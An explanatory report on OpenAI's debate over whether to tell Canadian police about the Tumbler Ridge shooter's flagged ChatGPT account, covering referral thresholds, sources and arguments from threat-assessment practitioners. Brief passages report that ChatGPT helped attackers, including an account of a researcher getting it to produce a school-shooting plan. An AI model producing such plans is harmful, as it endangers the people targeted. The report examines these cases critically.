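# OpenAI's June 2025 debate over reporting Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT conversations to police

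## The shooting, the banned account and how the debate became public

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in the Canadian province of British Columbia, and then killed herself. In June 2025, she had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the San Francisco company OpenAI. An automated system flagged her account for human review, and staff debated whether to volunteer her details and conversations to the police. OpenAI's leaders decided against it, and the company banned the account. The public learned of the debate and the ban from a newspaper ten days after the attack. People have since argued about whether OpenAI should have told the police, and whether the choice should have been left to a company.

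### June 2025

The first public account of the debate was The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). According to its unnamed sources, described as "people familiar with the matter", Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence over several days, and an automated review system flagged her messages. About a dozen staff debated whether to act. Some of them read the messages as a sign of possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian law enforcement, but the leaders decided not to.

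That is nearly everything the Journal reported about the debate. Its story does not say how many staff wanted to call the police, name the leaders, give anyone's arguments against calling, or quote any of her messages to ChatGPT. Some retellings have since confused the details it did report. The Journal reported that software flagged the account and leaders made the decision, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, wrote for Fortune that employees flagged the account and that the dozen staff themselves decided against alerting the authorities.

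The Journal's headline also caused some confusion. Staff Sergeant Kris Clark of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the force that polices Tumbler Ridge, called it "somewhat misleading", according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account after attack* (2026). Clark pointed out that OpenAI had flagged the account internally but did not contact the authorities until after the shooting.

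OpenAI's version of events comes mainly from a letter of 26 February 2026 from O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. According to the letter, OpenAI staff read the flagged account's conversations to decide whether the user had broken the company's usage policies and whether the case warranted a referral. They found a violation, and OpenAI banned the account. But O'Leary wrote that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. A spokeswoman had earlier told the Journal that this threshold was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

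Van Rootselaar was probably 17 at the time. The RCMP gave her age as 18 on the day after the attack, so she was born between February 2007 and February 2008 and could have been 17 or 18 in June 2025. Her birth date is usually given as 4 August 2007, which would make her 17 throughout that June, but the RCMP's February releases do not confirm it. The other available check is a reporter's rough estimate, in CJDC-TV's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's family led 'almost nomadic life' during childhood* (2026), that she was eight or nine when a judge ruled in a family custody case in 2015. Eight fits the August date if the ruling came late in the year, but nine does not. O'Leary's letter gives no age for the account holder, so it does not show whether the reviewers knew or thought they were reading a minor's conversations.

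### The attack and the differing totals

Police received a report of an active shooter at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School at about 1:20 p.m. Pacific time on 10 February. Van Rootselaar had already killed her mother and her half-brother at their home. Local officers reached the school within two minutes and came under fire as they approached. Inside they found Van Rootselaar dead, apparently by suicide. Two days later the RCMP (2026) published the list of victims. Abel Mwansa, Kylie Smith, Zoey Benoit and Ticaria Lampert, all 12, died at the school, as did Ezekiel Schofield, 13, and Shannda Aviugana-Durand, a 39-year-old educator. Jennifer Jacobs, 39, and Emmett Jacobs, 11, died at the home.

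Accounts of the shooting give totals of eight, nine or ten dead. Van Rootselaar killed eight people, and the total of nine includes her. The total of ten comes from a police mistake on the first day. The RCMP's *Police Emergency Alert incident in Tumbler Ridge cancelled* (2026) listed six victims dead in the school, two at the home and one who had died on the way to hospital, which made ten with the attacker. The next day, the RCMP's *Tumbler Ridge fatal shootings* (2026) corrected the count, because one victim police had believed dead was alive and was one of two people taken to hospital by air ambulance.

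The injury figures are harder to reconcile. The Journal reported at least 25 injured, and the B.C. government (2026), in a July announcement about legal action, reported 27 wounded. But in their correction of 11 February, police said responders had taken approximately 25 people with possible injuries to the local clinic, where medical assessment found no discernible physical injuries. Adding the two airlifted victims, a 12-year-old girl and a 19-year-old woman, would give 27, which is presumably how the province reached its number. On the police account, then, only those two had confirmed physical injuries. The same provincial announcement attributes all eight deaths to the attack at the school, though two happened at the home.

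### From the attack to the apology

By coincidence, OpenAI met with the British Columbia government on the day of the shooting and the day after. Premier David Eby later described the timing to reporters, as reported in CFJC Today's *Eby says it looks like OpenAI could have prevented 'horrific' Tumbler Ridge* (2026). Rick Glumac, the province's minister of state for artificial intelligence, met the company to discuss regulation at around 1:30 p.m. on 10 February, about ten minutes after the first call to police. Eby's principal secretary, Meghan Sali, met its representatives on 11 February, a couple of hours after the RCMP publicly named Van Rootselaar.

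The best evidence of what OpenAI told officials at that second meeting is the province's statement, quoted in Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026). The two sides had arranged the meeting weeks earlier to discuss a possible OpenAI office in Canada. The company "did not inform any member of government that they had potential evidence", according to the statement. On 12 February OpenAI asked the province for contact information for the RCMP, and the province's director of policing and law enforcement services put the company in touch with the police.

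So OpenAI told the province nothing about the account on 11 February. The statement does not show whether its representatives in the room knew about the account. Police had released the name perhaps two hours earlier, and O'Leary's letter does not give the time when OpenAI matched it to the banned account. Eby was angry about the delay when he set out the dates on 23 February, but four days later he was more generous about the company's conduct after the attack. *Eby credits OpenAI for coming clean after mass killings in Tumbler Ridge* (The Canadian Press, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company "did come forward" and had not tried to cover anything up, though he still called its earlier silence a "colossal, horrific mistake".

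The request of 12 February is the best available clue to when OpenAI first contacted the RCMP. The police have confirmed only that the company contacted them after the shooting. By 13 February, according to the RCMP's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), a specialized team was assessing Van Rootselaar's online activity and reviewing earlier police dealings with her. The investigation of her online activity therefore began at least a week before the press wrote about her ChatGPT account. No public information shows whether OpenAI's contact with the police contributed to it.

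The Journal's story appeared on Friday 20 February. OpenAI confirmed the central facts the same day, having already confirmed some of them to the Journal for the story. According to CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, OpenAI said that automated tools and human investigators had identified the account in June 2025, and that the company had banned it, considered a referral and decided the interactions did not warrant one. A company spokesperson added that after the attack OpenAI had "proactively" given the RCMP information about Van Rootselaar and her use of ChatGPT. The next day the B.C. government (2026) released a statement in which Eby called the reports "profoundly disturbing" and said police were seeking orders to preserve evidence held by AI and social media companies.

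Solomon and other federal ministers summoned OpenAI to a meeting in Ottawa on 24 February. O'Leary's letter followed two days later and included two facts that were not in the press statement. Van Rootselaar had used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public and then shared with the police. OpenAI had also loosened its referral criteria in the months before the letter, and under the new criteria it would have referred the June 2025 account.

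Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised Eby and Darryl Krakowka, the mayor of Tumbler Ridge, that he would apologize to the town. His letter is dated 23 April, and Tumbler RidgeLines, a local news site, published it the next day in *OpenAI apologizes to Tumbler Ridge* (2026). Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement to the account". He did not say that the case had met the referral threshold in June 2025 or that anyone had misapplied the threshold, and he did not mention the staff who had wanted to call the police. He added nothing to O'Leary's explanation of the decision. Eby publicly called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez).

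Families of victims sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 29 April. Thirty more complaints followed on 2 September, and the province sued later that month. In October the US Attorney's office in Seattle announced the arrest of an American man on a charge of conspiring with Van Rootselaar. The RCMP had said the day after the attack that they believed she acted alone. No court has yet decided the conspiracy charge.

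### How much weight the sources can bear

Almost everything beyond this outline comes from reporters' anonymous sources, OpenAI, or lawyers suing OpenAI, all of whom had something to gain or lose from what they said.

The public learned of the disagreement from the unnamed people who described it to the Journal. OpenAI confirmed that it had considered a referral, but when the Journal published, only their word supported the rest of their account, including the claims that a dozen staff were involved and that some urged leaders to contact the police. Readers cannot tell whether these people took part in the debate or heard about it from colleagues, whether they had read the conversations themselves, or which side they took. Their account is decent evidence that some employees wanted to call the police, but much weaker evidence that those employees judged the danger correctly, because that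 depends on messages the Journal did not print.

In September 2026 the American magazine Mother Jones published what it described as conversations between Van Rootselaar and ChatGPT. The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026) pointed out that the magazine did not disclose its sources. Purported transcripts can be far more informative than a summary, but only if readers know where they came from and what was left out.

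OpenAI knows more than anyone about its own rules and records, and its statements are most believable where they hurt it. It had no evident reason to invent a second account that its detection system missed, or to volunteer that it would now refer a case it had once declined to refer. Its claim that reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning is less reliable, because the company made it in its own defence under pressure from ministers, repeated it when it faced litigation, and nobody can check it without the conversations. The spokeswoman also referred to imminent *risk*, while O'Leary referred to imminent *planning*, and a person can pose a risk without having typed out a plan. O'Leary's letter does not mention disagreement among staff, which neither confirms nor refutes the Journal's account of it.

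Court complaints supply the most detail but also need the most care, because each presents only what one side hopes to prove. Plaintiffs may include allegations "on information and belief", meaning that they think them true but do not know first-hand. One of the April complaints, filed on behalf of Maya Gebala, the 12-year-old whom an air ambulance took to hospital, alleges that OpenAI's system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" and that a safety team urged management to notify the authorities, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. If the quoted label is genuine, it is hard to reconcile with O'Leary's denial that the company saw credible and imminent planning, though an automated category is not a reviewer's finding. In the September complaints, plaintiffs go further and accuse executives of putting the company's image ahead of public safety, according to OPB's *New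 lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). No court has tested these allegations. Where a complaint matches the Journal's story, it may not be independent confirmation, because the lawyers may have drawn on that story.

In February, the province described meetings that its own officials had attended, so it is a good source on them. By July it was preparing to sue, and its announcement referred to "explicit, flagged threats" that Van Rootselaar had made on ChatGPT. The Journal's sources had described scenarios involving gun violence, which are not necessarily threats. The July announcement quotes no message that would show which description is right.

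The police are withholding evidence that could resolve some of these points. In the RCMP's *Statement on Tumbler Ridge criminal investigation and recent announcement* (2026), dated 7 July, investigators said they were still analyzing seized devices and collecting data from her online accounts, with help from the FBI. They warned against assuming that they lacked information just because they had not published it, since they had to protect any future prosecution. A coroner's inquest is still to come, and the RCMP has promised to participate fully.

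## How OpenAI screened violent conversations and when it called the police

*Our commitment to community safety* (2026) is the most detailed description of how OpenAI handles violent conversations. OpenAI published it on 28 April, ten months after banning Van Rootselaar's account and the day before victims' families sued in San Francisco, so some of the steps it describes may be newer than the case. The evidence about June 2025 is more limited and comes mainly from a few sentences in O'Leary's letter, the spokeswoman's statement of the referral threshold and the Journal's unnamed sources. The published rule closest in time is a policy summary from August 2025.

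### From software to a human reader

Software screens conversations first because there are too many for people to read. Mother Jones reported in spring 2026, citing OpenAI's figures, that the company had more than 800 million users and received over 2.5 billion queries a day. If software flagged one query in a million, staff would have more than 2,500 to read every day.

According to the April post, OpenAI's tools include classifiers (programs that sort text into categories, such as threats), reasoning models (language models that work through a problem in steps), blocklists and hash-matching. Hash-matching compares files with digital fingerprints of known harmful files. It only finds copies, so it would help little with scenarios a user had just typed. O'Leary confirmed that an automated system detected the account in June 2025, but did not name the tool or describe the messages that triggered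 it.

Engineers have to make this software sensitive enough to catch dangerous users without overwhelming reviewers with crime fiction and history homework. This sensitivity setting is separate from the referral threshold, and O'Leary's letter mentions it only in a promise to reassess it periodically. The software flagged the account at issue in June 2025, so the dispute is about what people did next.

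OpenAI wrote in the April post that trained staff assess flagged activity in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because software can detect a worrying signal without capturing intent. The company limits these reviewers' access to user information and requires them to keep it confidential.

O'Leary's letter confirms that the June 2025 account went to human review. The August 2025 summary, which Mother Jones quoted, described the reviewers as "a small team trained on our usage policies" who could ban accounts. Neither source shows how much of Van Rootselaar's history the reviewers read. O'Leary wrote that the company judged the case on "what we could see at that time", which could mean the whole account or part of it. Reviewers probably knew nothing about her life beyond what she had typed.

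### Dismissal, ban or deeper investigation

According to OpenAI's April description, reviewers can dismiss a flagged case as low risk, ban the user, or escalate the case. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and OpenAI says it also tries to stop the person from opening new ones. Users can appeal. A small subset of cases, those with signs of serious real-world harm, go to a more in-depth investigation, in which staff assess the overall risk using "structured criteria". Referrals to police come from these investigations.

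Sources document that in June 2025 OpenAI detected the conversations, had people review them and banned the account. Only the April post describes an investigation with structured criteria. The Journal reported that a dozen staff debated the case and leaders settled it, which suggests that it went well beyond routine review, but not that anyone measured it against a fixed list of criteria. There is also no sign that outside specialists took part. O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts "now" help with difficult cases, which implies that they didn't before.

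Reviewers can ban a user for breaking the rules, but to refer someone to the police they must judge what that person may do next. OpenAI wrote in April that most bans for violence involve only the company and the user. So the decision to ban Van Rootselaar without calling the police does not show that reviewers thought she was harmless, or that they thought she was about to hurt anyone.

OpenAI has since added responses less drastic than calling the police. In autumn 2025 it introduced parental controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's. Since July 2026, parents with linked accounts have received an alert when OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). In October the company announced that ChatGPT could end chats in which a user seems fixated on violence, and that it might pause an account after several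 such chats. The alert would have been relevant to Van Rootselaar, who was probably 17, only if she and a parent had linked their accounts.

### What "credible" and "imminent" demand

As the spokeswoman described it, the June 2025 threshold required a risk to be both credible and imminent. Neither O'Leary's letter nor the April post defines these terms, so their ordinary meanings are the best guide. A risk is credible if a reviewer has reason to take it seriously, because the user seems to intend violence and could carry it out. It is imminent if it could soon turn into violence. A thriller writer's scene about a shooting tomorrow morning does not pose a credible risk. If a user sincerely intends to attack someone some day, the risk may be credible but is not imminent.

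The target, means and timing help a reviewer judge a threat. A named target and access to a weapon make it more credible, and a date can show that it is imminent. O'Leary said the newer criteria were "more flexible" to allow for users who may not discuss these details in a ChatGPT conversation. That suggests reviewers used to rely heavily on these details, though O'Leary did not say the old criteria required all three.

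The requirement that a threat be imminent was a particular obstacle in this case. The attack came almost eight months after the ban, which would not ordinarily count as imminent, so even a reviewer who had foreseen it in June might have concluded that the case did not meet the requirement. Such a test suits emergencies much better than dangers that build slowly.

A person with direct knowledge of OpenAI's safety operations told Mother Jones that the triggers for a referral can vary with each country's regulations. O'Leary promised to strengthen the criteria in light of "the Canadian context", so OpenAI may have had no rule specific to Canada in June 2025.

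### How the wording changed

| Date of the rule | Wording | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | A credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others | OpenAI's spokeswoman, speaking to the Journal in February 2026 |
| August 2025 | "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others"; OpenAI "may refer" the case | OpenAI's policy summary, quoted by Mother Jones |
| February 2026 | "potential risk of imminent violence", even if the user has not discussed target, means and timing | O'Leary |
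| April 2026 | "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", with the same flexibility; "we notify law enforcement" | OpenAI |

Some of these differences probably mean little. The August summary leaves out "credible", but OpenAI's earlier and later descriptions of the rule include it, so the company may have been writing loosely. The April wording drops "serious physical", although OpenAI still reserves the in-depth investigation for potentially serious harm.

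The change from "may refer" to "we notify" could be more important. In August, OpenAI could still choose not to call the police when a case met its test, but in April it said that it does notify them. In August it also ruled out referring self-harm cases, citing privacy.

The biggest change is in the evidence a reviewer needs. The April post still uses "credible" and "imminent", but a reviewer can now infer both qualities from a conversation in which the user has stated no target, means or timing. OpenAI also wrote of a "potential risk" in such cases. Taken literally, that phrase sets a low bar, since a risk is already only a possibility, and the company has not explained how low the bar is. It declined to answer Mother Jones's written questions about how it handles cases of violence risk, and did not respond to questions about the experts it consults.

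### When the criteria changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had worked on the new criteria "several months ago". The letter came 16 days after the attack, so OpenAI must have begun revising the rule before the attack. The August summary has none of the newer language about flexibility, which fits a change in autumn 2025, though a short summary could have left it out. O'Leary didn't say when the looser criteria took effect, so they could have taken effect later in the winter. The company's word is the only evidence for any of this timing.

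O'Leary's letter combined criteria that OpenAI said it had already loosened with new promises prompted by the ministers' meeting. News coverage made this sequence harder to follow. In *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols*, Osman (2026) wrote for The Logic that the company was making "immediate changes" after criticism from Canadian ministers, and Mother Jones referred to changes made after Tumbler Ridge.

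If the looser criteria were in force before 10 February, then for some time OpenAI had both a record of the banned account and a rule that, by its own later statement, would have led it to call the police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account "if it were discovered today", which covers new discoveries but not old bans. Neither the letter nor the April post mentions reviewing earlier cases. Whether a review would have been practical depends on how many people OpenAI had banned for violence and how long it kept their conversations.

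### An invented case under both tests

Suppose a user spends four evenings describing scenes of someone shooting people in a public building, but names no victim, date or weapon. A classifier flags the conversations, and a reviewer reads them.

Under the June 2025 test, the reviewer might well ban the user for breaking the rules on violence, but a referral would be much harder to justify. The repetition is worrying and may suggest serious interest, but nothing identifies anyone in danger, points to a date or indicates that the user has the means to act. Even a reviewer who found the danger credible would struggle to call it imminent, so the case would probably end with the ban.

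Under the April 2026 description, the missing details no longer rule out a referral. The reviewer could escalate the case, and an investigator could ask a behavioural expert how to interpret four evenings of such scenes. If the user is plainly drafting a novel, with characters and chapters, OpenAI would probably still not refer the case. But if the user writes in the first person, describes a building they visit every day and keeps returning to a grievance against the people there, an investigator could now reasonably infer a credible and imminent risk, even though the user has named no victim, date or weapon.

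The looser rule therefore allows a referral in this case but does not require one. OpenAI has not published how much weight its investigators give to persistence, a grievance or the user's tone, so two careful people could apply the April description to the same conversations and disagree about whether to refer them.

O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would now refer the June 2025 account suggests that its conversations contained more than the bare facts of the invented case, or that the new threshold is very low. OpenAI also made that judgment knowing that eight people had died. A fairer test of the new criteria would mix the conversations with those of users who never hurt anyone and give them all to reviewers who did not know what followed. Outsiders may soon be able to judge for themselves, since a California judge has ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's exchanges with ChatGPT, according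 to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

### How often OpenAI called the police

The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's referrals at 15 to 30 a year. With 800 million users, that is one referral a year for every 27 to 53 million people. Concern inside the company went beyond the Van Rootselaar case. In May 2026, Wells reported in the Journal that staff had objected when the company did not alert the authorities to users describing plans for real-world violence (*OpenAI employees have raised alarms internally over failures to alert law enforcement*).

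OpenAI disclosed in a post on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals between July and September. At that pace it would make over 800 in a year, more than 26 times the top of the Journal's range.

This is the best available evidence that OpenAI's practice changed along with its wording, but it does not show how much of the increase came from the looser criteria. More people may have been using ChatGPT, or the software may have caught more of them. The two figures also may not count the same things. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier total for comparison and no breakdown by country or agency. OpenAI also did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Without knowing what police found in each case, outsiders cannot estimate how many referrals were false alarms, about people who would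 not have committed violence.

OpenAI wrote that its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports in support. One, as Rijo summarized it, concerned a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, whom police accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty.

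The Brazilian case shows that a referral about someone outside the United States can reach local police through the FBI. The farmer's lawyer argues that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed and left out ChatGPT's replies, which could make it harder to tell a plan from a story that the chatbot had helped to develop. The case is a poor illustration of the looser criteria, because the accusation involves an identifiable target and reviewers might have seen grounds for a referral under the old test too.

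OpenAI had also given police information on its own initiative before June 2025. After a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, it found an account it believed belonged to the suspect and shared information with law enforcement, according to a company statement that Mother Jones quoted. The attack had already happened, so OpenAI did not have to predict violence.

OpenAI's published statistics on government requests for user data count only requests from the authorities, not the referrals OpenAI makes unprompted. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests for January to June 2026. In the previous six months OpenAI received ten and disclosed data in response to one. Police must already have a reason to ask before they can seek data without a court order or other legal process. OpenAI judges these requests by a separate test from the one it uses for referrals, and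 allows disclosure if it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious physical injury (OpenAI, 2025).

### The four commitments in O'Leary's letter

O'Leary made four commitments to the Canadian government on 26 February. Osman reported that Eby called the changes "cold comfort" to those affected by the shooting. The evidence that OpenAI carried out the commitments is uneven.

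O'Leary first promised to keep strengthening the referral criteria with the Canadian government and experts, and to be transparent about reports to law enforcement. In the same part of the letter, OpenAI said it would now refer the June 2025 account. The April post describes the flexible criteria and the use of experts, but both were already in the letter, so the post doesn't show that the criteria were strengthened further. On transparency, the company has released the October total and promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. Rijo noted that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referral counts by country, which Canadians would need to judge the promise made to them.

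OpenAI has asked the B.C. Supreme Court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner requiring the company to produce documents related to the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). The company may have good legal grounds, but the challenge fits poorly with a promise of openness.

O'Leary also committed OpenAI to setting up direct points of contact with Canadian police, so that information about possible violence would reach them quickly. OpenAI needed such contacts, since two days after the attack it had asked the province how to reach the RCMP. The April post does not mention a Canadian contact, but it was written for users everywhere and might have left one out even if it existed.

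OpenAI also promised to connect users in distress with support in their own country or region, such as local helplines. In April it wrote that ChatGPT "surfaces localized crisis resources". That matches the promise, but the post does not show whether the feature was new or had improved since February.

The remaining commitment was to get better at finding people who return after a ban. OpenAI already had a system for this, but it discovered the second account only after police had named Van Rootselaar. In the April post, OpenAI again described banning a user's other accounts and trying to stop new ones. It did not report how many banned users come back or how quickly it finds them, which it would need to do to show progress.

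British Columbia alleged in its September lawsuit that OpenAI had never delivered the safety reforms it promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). No court has tested that claim. The 200 referrals in a single quarter are hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI delivered none of the reforms, but neither the April post nor the October count would refute the claim as it applies to banned users who return.

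## The case for telling the Canadian police

None of the employees who wanted to call the police in June 2025 has publicly explained why. The Wall Street Journal's sources said only that these employees saw a possible sign of real-world violence in the posts. The sources did not say which messages worried them most, or how they answered the objection that the case fell short of OpenAI's referral threshold. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, has spoken on the record, but his comments were about the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves.

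Lawyers for the victims give a fuller account, which no court has tested. According to OPB, they allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, which investigates serious misuse, decided the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. In one complaint, a seventh-grade teacher at the school describes the people who urged OpenAI to contact police as trained threat-assessment professionals. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, says the team reports to him. He called several of the lawyers' claims about the decision false, but in his published remarks he does not say whether the team recommended telling the police.

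The June 2025 threshold required a threat to be both credible and imminent. The lawyers allege that the team found a credible threat, but their account of the finding doesn't mention imminence. So even if the allegation is true, it doesn't show why the dissenting staff wanted to call the police. They may have thought the danger was also imminent and that the leaders were misapplying the rule. Or they may have thought a credible threat to shoot people was reason enough to call, whatever the rule required.

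The most developed arguments for a referral come from people who practise threat assessment, gathering information about a worrying person from many sources to judge the danger and choose a response. In spring 2026 Mother Jones interviewed five leaders in the field from the United States and Canada, most of them anonymously. The June 2025 conversations were not public at the time, so they reasoned from other cases, and nobody knows whether OpenAI's dissenters reasoned the same way.

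### What attackers reveal beforehand

The practitioners start with leakage, their term for an attacker telling others about violent thoughts or plans before an attack. The attacker might boast to a friend, post a message online or warn a classmate to stay home.

*Averting Targeted School Violence* (2021), a study by the US Secret Service's National Threat Assessment Center, examined 67 foiled plots against American schools from 2006 to 2018. Of the 100 plotters involved, 94% had communicated their intentions in speech, in messages or online. About three-quarters of the plots were discovered because a plotter had talked about them.

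These figures are weaker evidence about attackers in general. The researchers studied only plots that someone had discovered, and people who talk about their plans are easier to catch, so plotters who told nobody were unlikely to be in the sample. The center's 2019 study of 41 school attacks that did take place partly answers this objection, since most of those attackers had also communicated an intent to attack. But neither study included a comparison group of young people who said violent things and never planned anything. A reviewer at OpenAI needs to know how often people who talk this way turn out to be plotters, but the researchers could show only that plotters usually talk.

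The Secret Service researchers concluded that classmates are best placed to notice and report worrying behaviour. A classmate knows whether someone has always made dark jokes or has changed in the past month, whereas an OpenAI reviewer has only the text. But people may tell a chatbot things they would hide from a friend, because they don't expect anyone to read them.

Some practitioners also think chatbot conversations can make a person more dangerous. Andrea Ringrose, who works in threat assessment in Vancouver, told Mother Jones about "facilitated fixation", in which vulnerable people look for validation and can, within minutes, put together a plan they couldn't have made alone. If Ringrose is right, several days of violent scenarios could be both a sign of danger and a way of preparing for violence. But Ringrose was describing cases in general, and another practitioner cautioned that individual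 examples do not prove the technology alone can cause violence.

### Why the company would need the police

A stranger or schoolmate who sees a frightening social media post can report it. Usually only the user and the company can see a ChatGPT conversation, so if OpenAI doesn't report it, the warning is unlikely to reach anyone else. One practitioner described to Mother Jones half a dozen recent threat cases involving chatbots, in which investigators learned of the chatbot use only after they had begun looking into the person for other reasons. These cases support the claim that such conversations stay hidden, but they also show that investigators sometimes find dangerous people without a company's help.

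OpenAI's staff can read what a user typed, but they cannot interview the user's mother, ask a teacher about recent behaviour or find out whether there are guns in the house. Police can do all of these things, and they may already have a file on the user. According to the Journal, police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. An officer who knew that could have found several days of gun-violence scenarios more alarming than an OpenAI reviewer did.

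After a mass shooting, investigators often discover that a relative, a teacher and a co-worker each noticed something, but that nobody had put their observations together. Threat-assessment teams, which combine mental-health and police expertise, exist to do that. On this view, OpenAI, like those other observers, had only some of the relevant information and was wrong to judge the danger from that alone.

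The argument depends on treating a referral as a request for someone better informed to check. A referral does not establish guilt or require that the person has committed a crime. The check might end with a phone call to a parent, an appointment with a counsellor, the removal of weapons from a home, or nothing at all. The Secret Service researchers similarly advised schools to step in before a student's behaviour warrants legal consequences. If police respond in proportion, a company can reasonably make a referral without being confident that the user will hurt someone, as long as it has good reason to think that somebody should look into the case.

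This is also why practitioners would object to a rule that the danger must be imminent before a company refers a case to police. Months before an attack, there may be time for treatment or for slowly winning a family's trust, but by the morning of the attack police can do little except try to stop it.

A ban cuts off one account but doesn't tell the family or the police why. One practitioner with decades of experience told Mother Jones that people often get past a ban and carry on, and Van Rootselaar had a second account. A Canadian law enforcement source said the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk: "Better to cut ties and have the person go use some alternative chatbot." The source was guessing at OpenAI's motives from the outside, but the practical complaint stands even if those motives were good. The ban left OpenAI unable to monitor the June 2025 account and alerted no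 one else who could monitor her. The Secret Service researchers similarly warned that removing a student from school does not eliminate the risk the student poses.

OpenAI could have banned the account and called the police the same day, so supporting a referral does not require opposing the ban.

### What earlier attacks could have taught OpenAI

By June 2025, OpenAI's leaders knew of at least two cases in which someone had used ChatGPT before an attack. Those cases made it harder for them to dismiss violent conversations as fantasy.

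In January 2025 a suicidal soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, after using ChatGPT to research explosives and ways to avoid surveillance. OpenAI said soon afterwards that ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warned him against harmful or illegal activities. So the company knew five months before it flagged Van Rootselaar's account that someone planning real violence had used ChatGPT to prepare. David Riedman, who studies school shootings, treats the Las Vegas case as an earlier warning that OpenAI should have heeded in *ChatGPT helped the Canadian school shooter plot an attack* (2026). He adds that the soldier had also researched an attack on a tourist site at the Grand Canyon.

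The second case, the Florida State University shooting of April 2025, was more recent and more similar. A gunman killed two people and injured six. OpenAI gave police information about the suspect's account only after the attack, so the case does not show that the company could have recognized the danger beforehand. But less than two months before the debate over Van Rootselaar, OpenAI had identified an account that it associated with a man accused of a school shooting.

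The public learned what was in that account only in April 2026, when the Tallahassee television station WCTV obtained the conversations from a state's attorney's office. According to the station, the suspect, Phoenix Ikner, had written about suicidal thoughts, asked what happens to school shooters in court and asked when the student union would be busiest. Ikner also asked for help with a weapon minutes before the shooting began. OpenAI could presumably have read these messages a year before the public did. It has not said whether its staff studied them or shared any lessons with the people who review flagged accounts.

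Florida's criminal investigation may answer that question. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 state prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats to harm others, and its policies on reporting possible crimes. OpenAI spokeswoman Kate Waters denied that the company was responsible for the shooting and said ChatGPT had given factual answers that were widely available elsewhere.

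In May 2025 a teenage boy in Finland stabbed three 14-year-old girls at his school. Mother Jones, citing a CNN report based on court documents, wrote that he had used ChatGPT for nearly four months to prepare and had made hundreds of queries, some of them about mass killings. The case is good evidence that attackers use chatbots over long periods. The attack came before the June debate, but there is no evidence that OpenAI knew by then that ChatGPT was involved, so the case is poor evidence of what the company's leaders should have known. OpenAI has not commented publicly on it.

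The same caution applies to Riedman's warnings. He wrote that in autumn 2025 he got ChatGPT to produce a plan for a school shooting, then sent OpenAI's safety team several messages and received no reply. If so, that reflects badly on how OpenAI handled outside reports, but it happened after it had banned Van Rootselaar.

The two cases OpenAI did know about should have made its leaders take seriously the possibility that a user who talked about violence would carry it out, but they were less useful for predicting which users would. Both men asked practical questions connected with a real place or a real plan, whereas the Journal's sources said that Van Rootselaar described scenarios. A reviewer who had studied the Florida conversations might have searched hers for similar questions and become more or less worried depending on what they found.

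### What the argument takes for granted

The practitioners' case depends on police doing something useful with a referral. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that in many cases police received reports and "didn't react appropriately". He also warned that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms, the main concern of people who defend OpenAI's decision.

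A referral would also have gone to the police, rather than directly to the trained threat-assessment teams in which the practitioners place their hopes. An officer in a small town might have passed the report to specialists, made a brief visit or filed it with the earlier incidents. Since the local police already knew of Van Rootselaar, one more report might have changed little. A defender of referral can fairly reply that police would have learned something new from the conversations about what she was thinking, and that without a report they had no chance to act on it. But this supports only the claim that a report would have improved the odds, by an amount nobody can calculate from the general argument.

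The case also assumes that her conversations stood out from the others reviewers were reading, and reviewers presumably see disturbing material all the time. The best sign that this account was unusual is that about a dozen people debated it. But staff have objected to other decisions not to call the police, and OpenAI has not disclosed how often it holds such debates.

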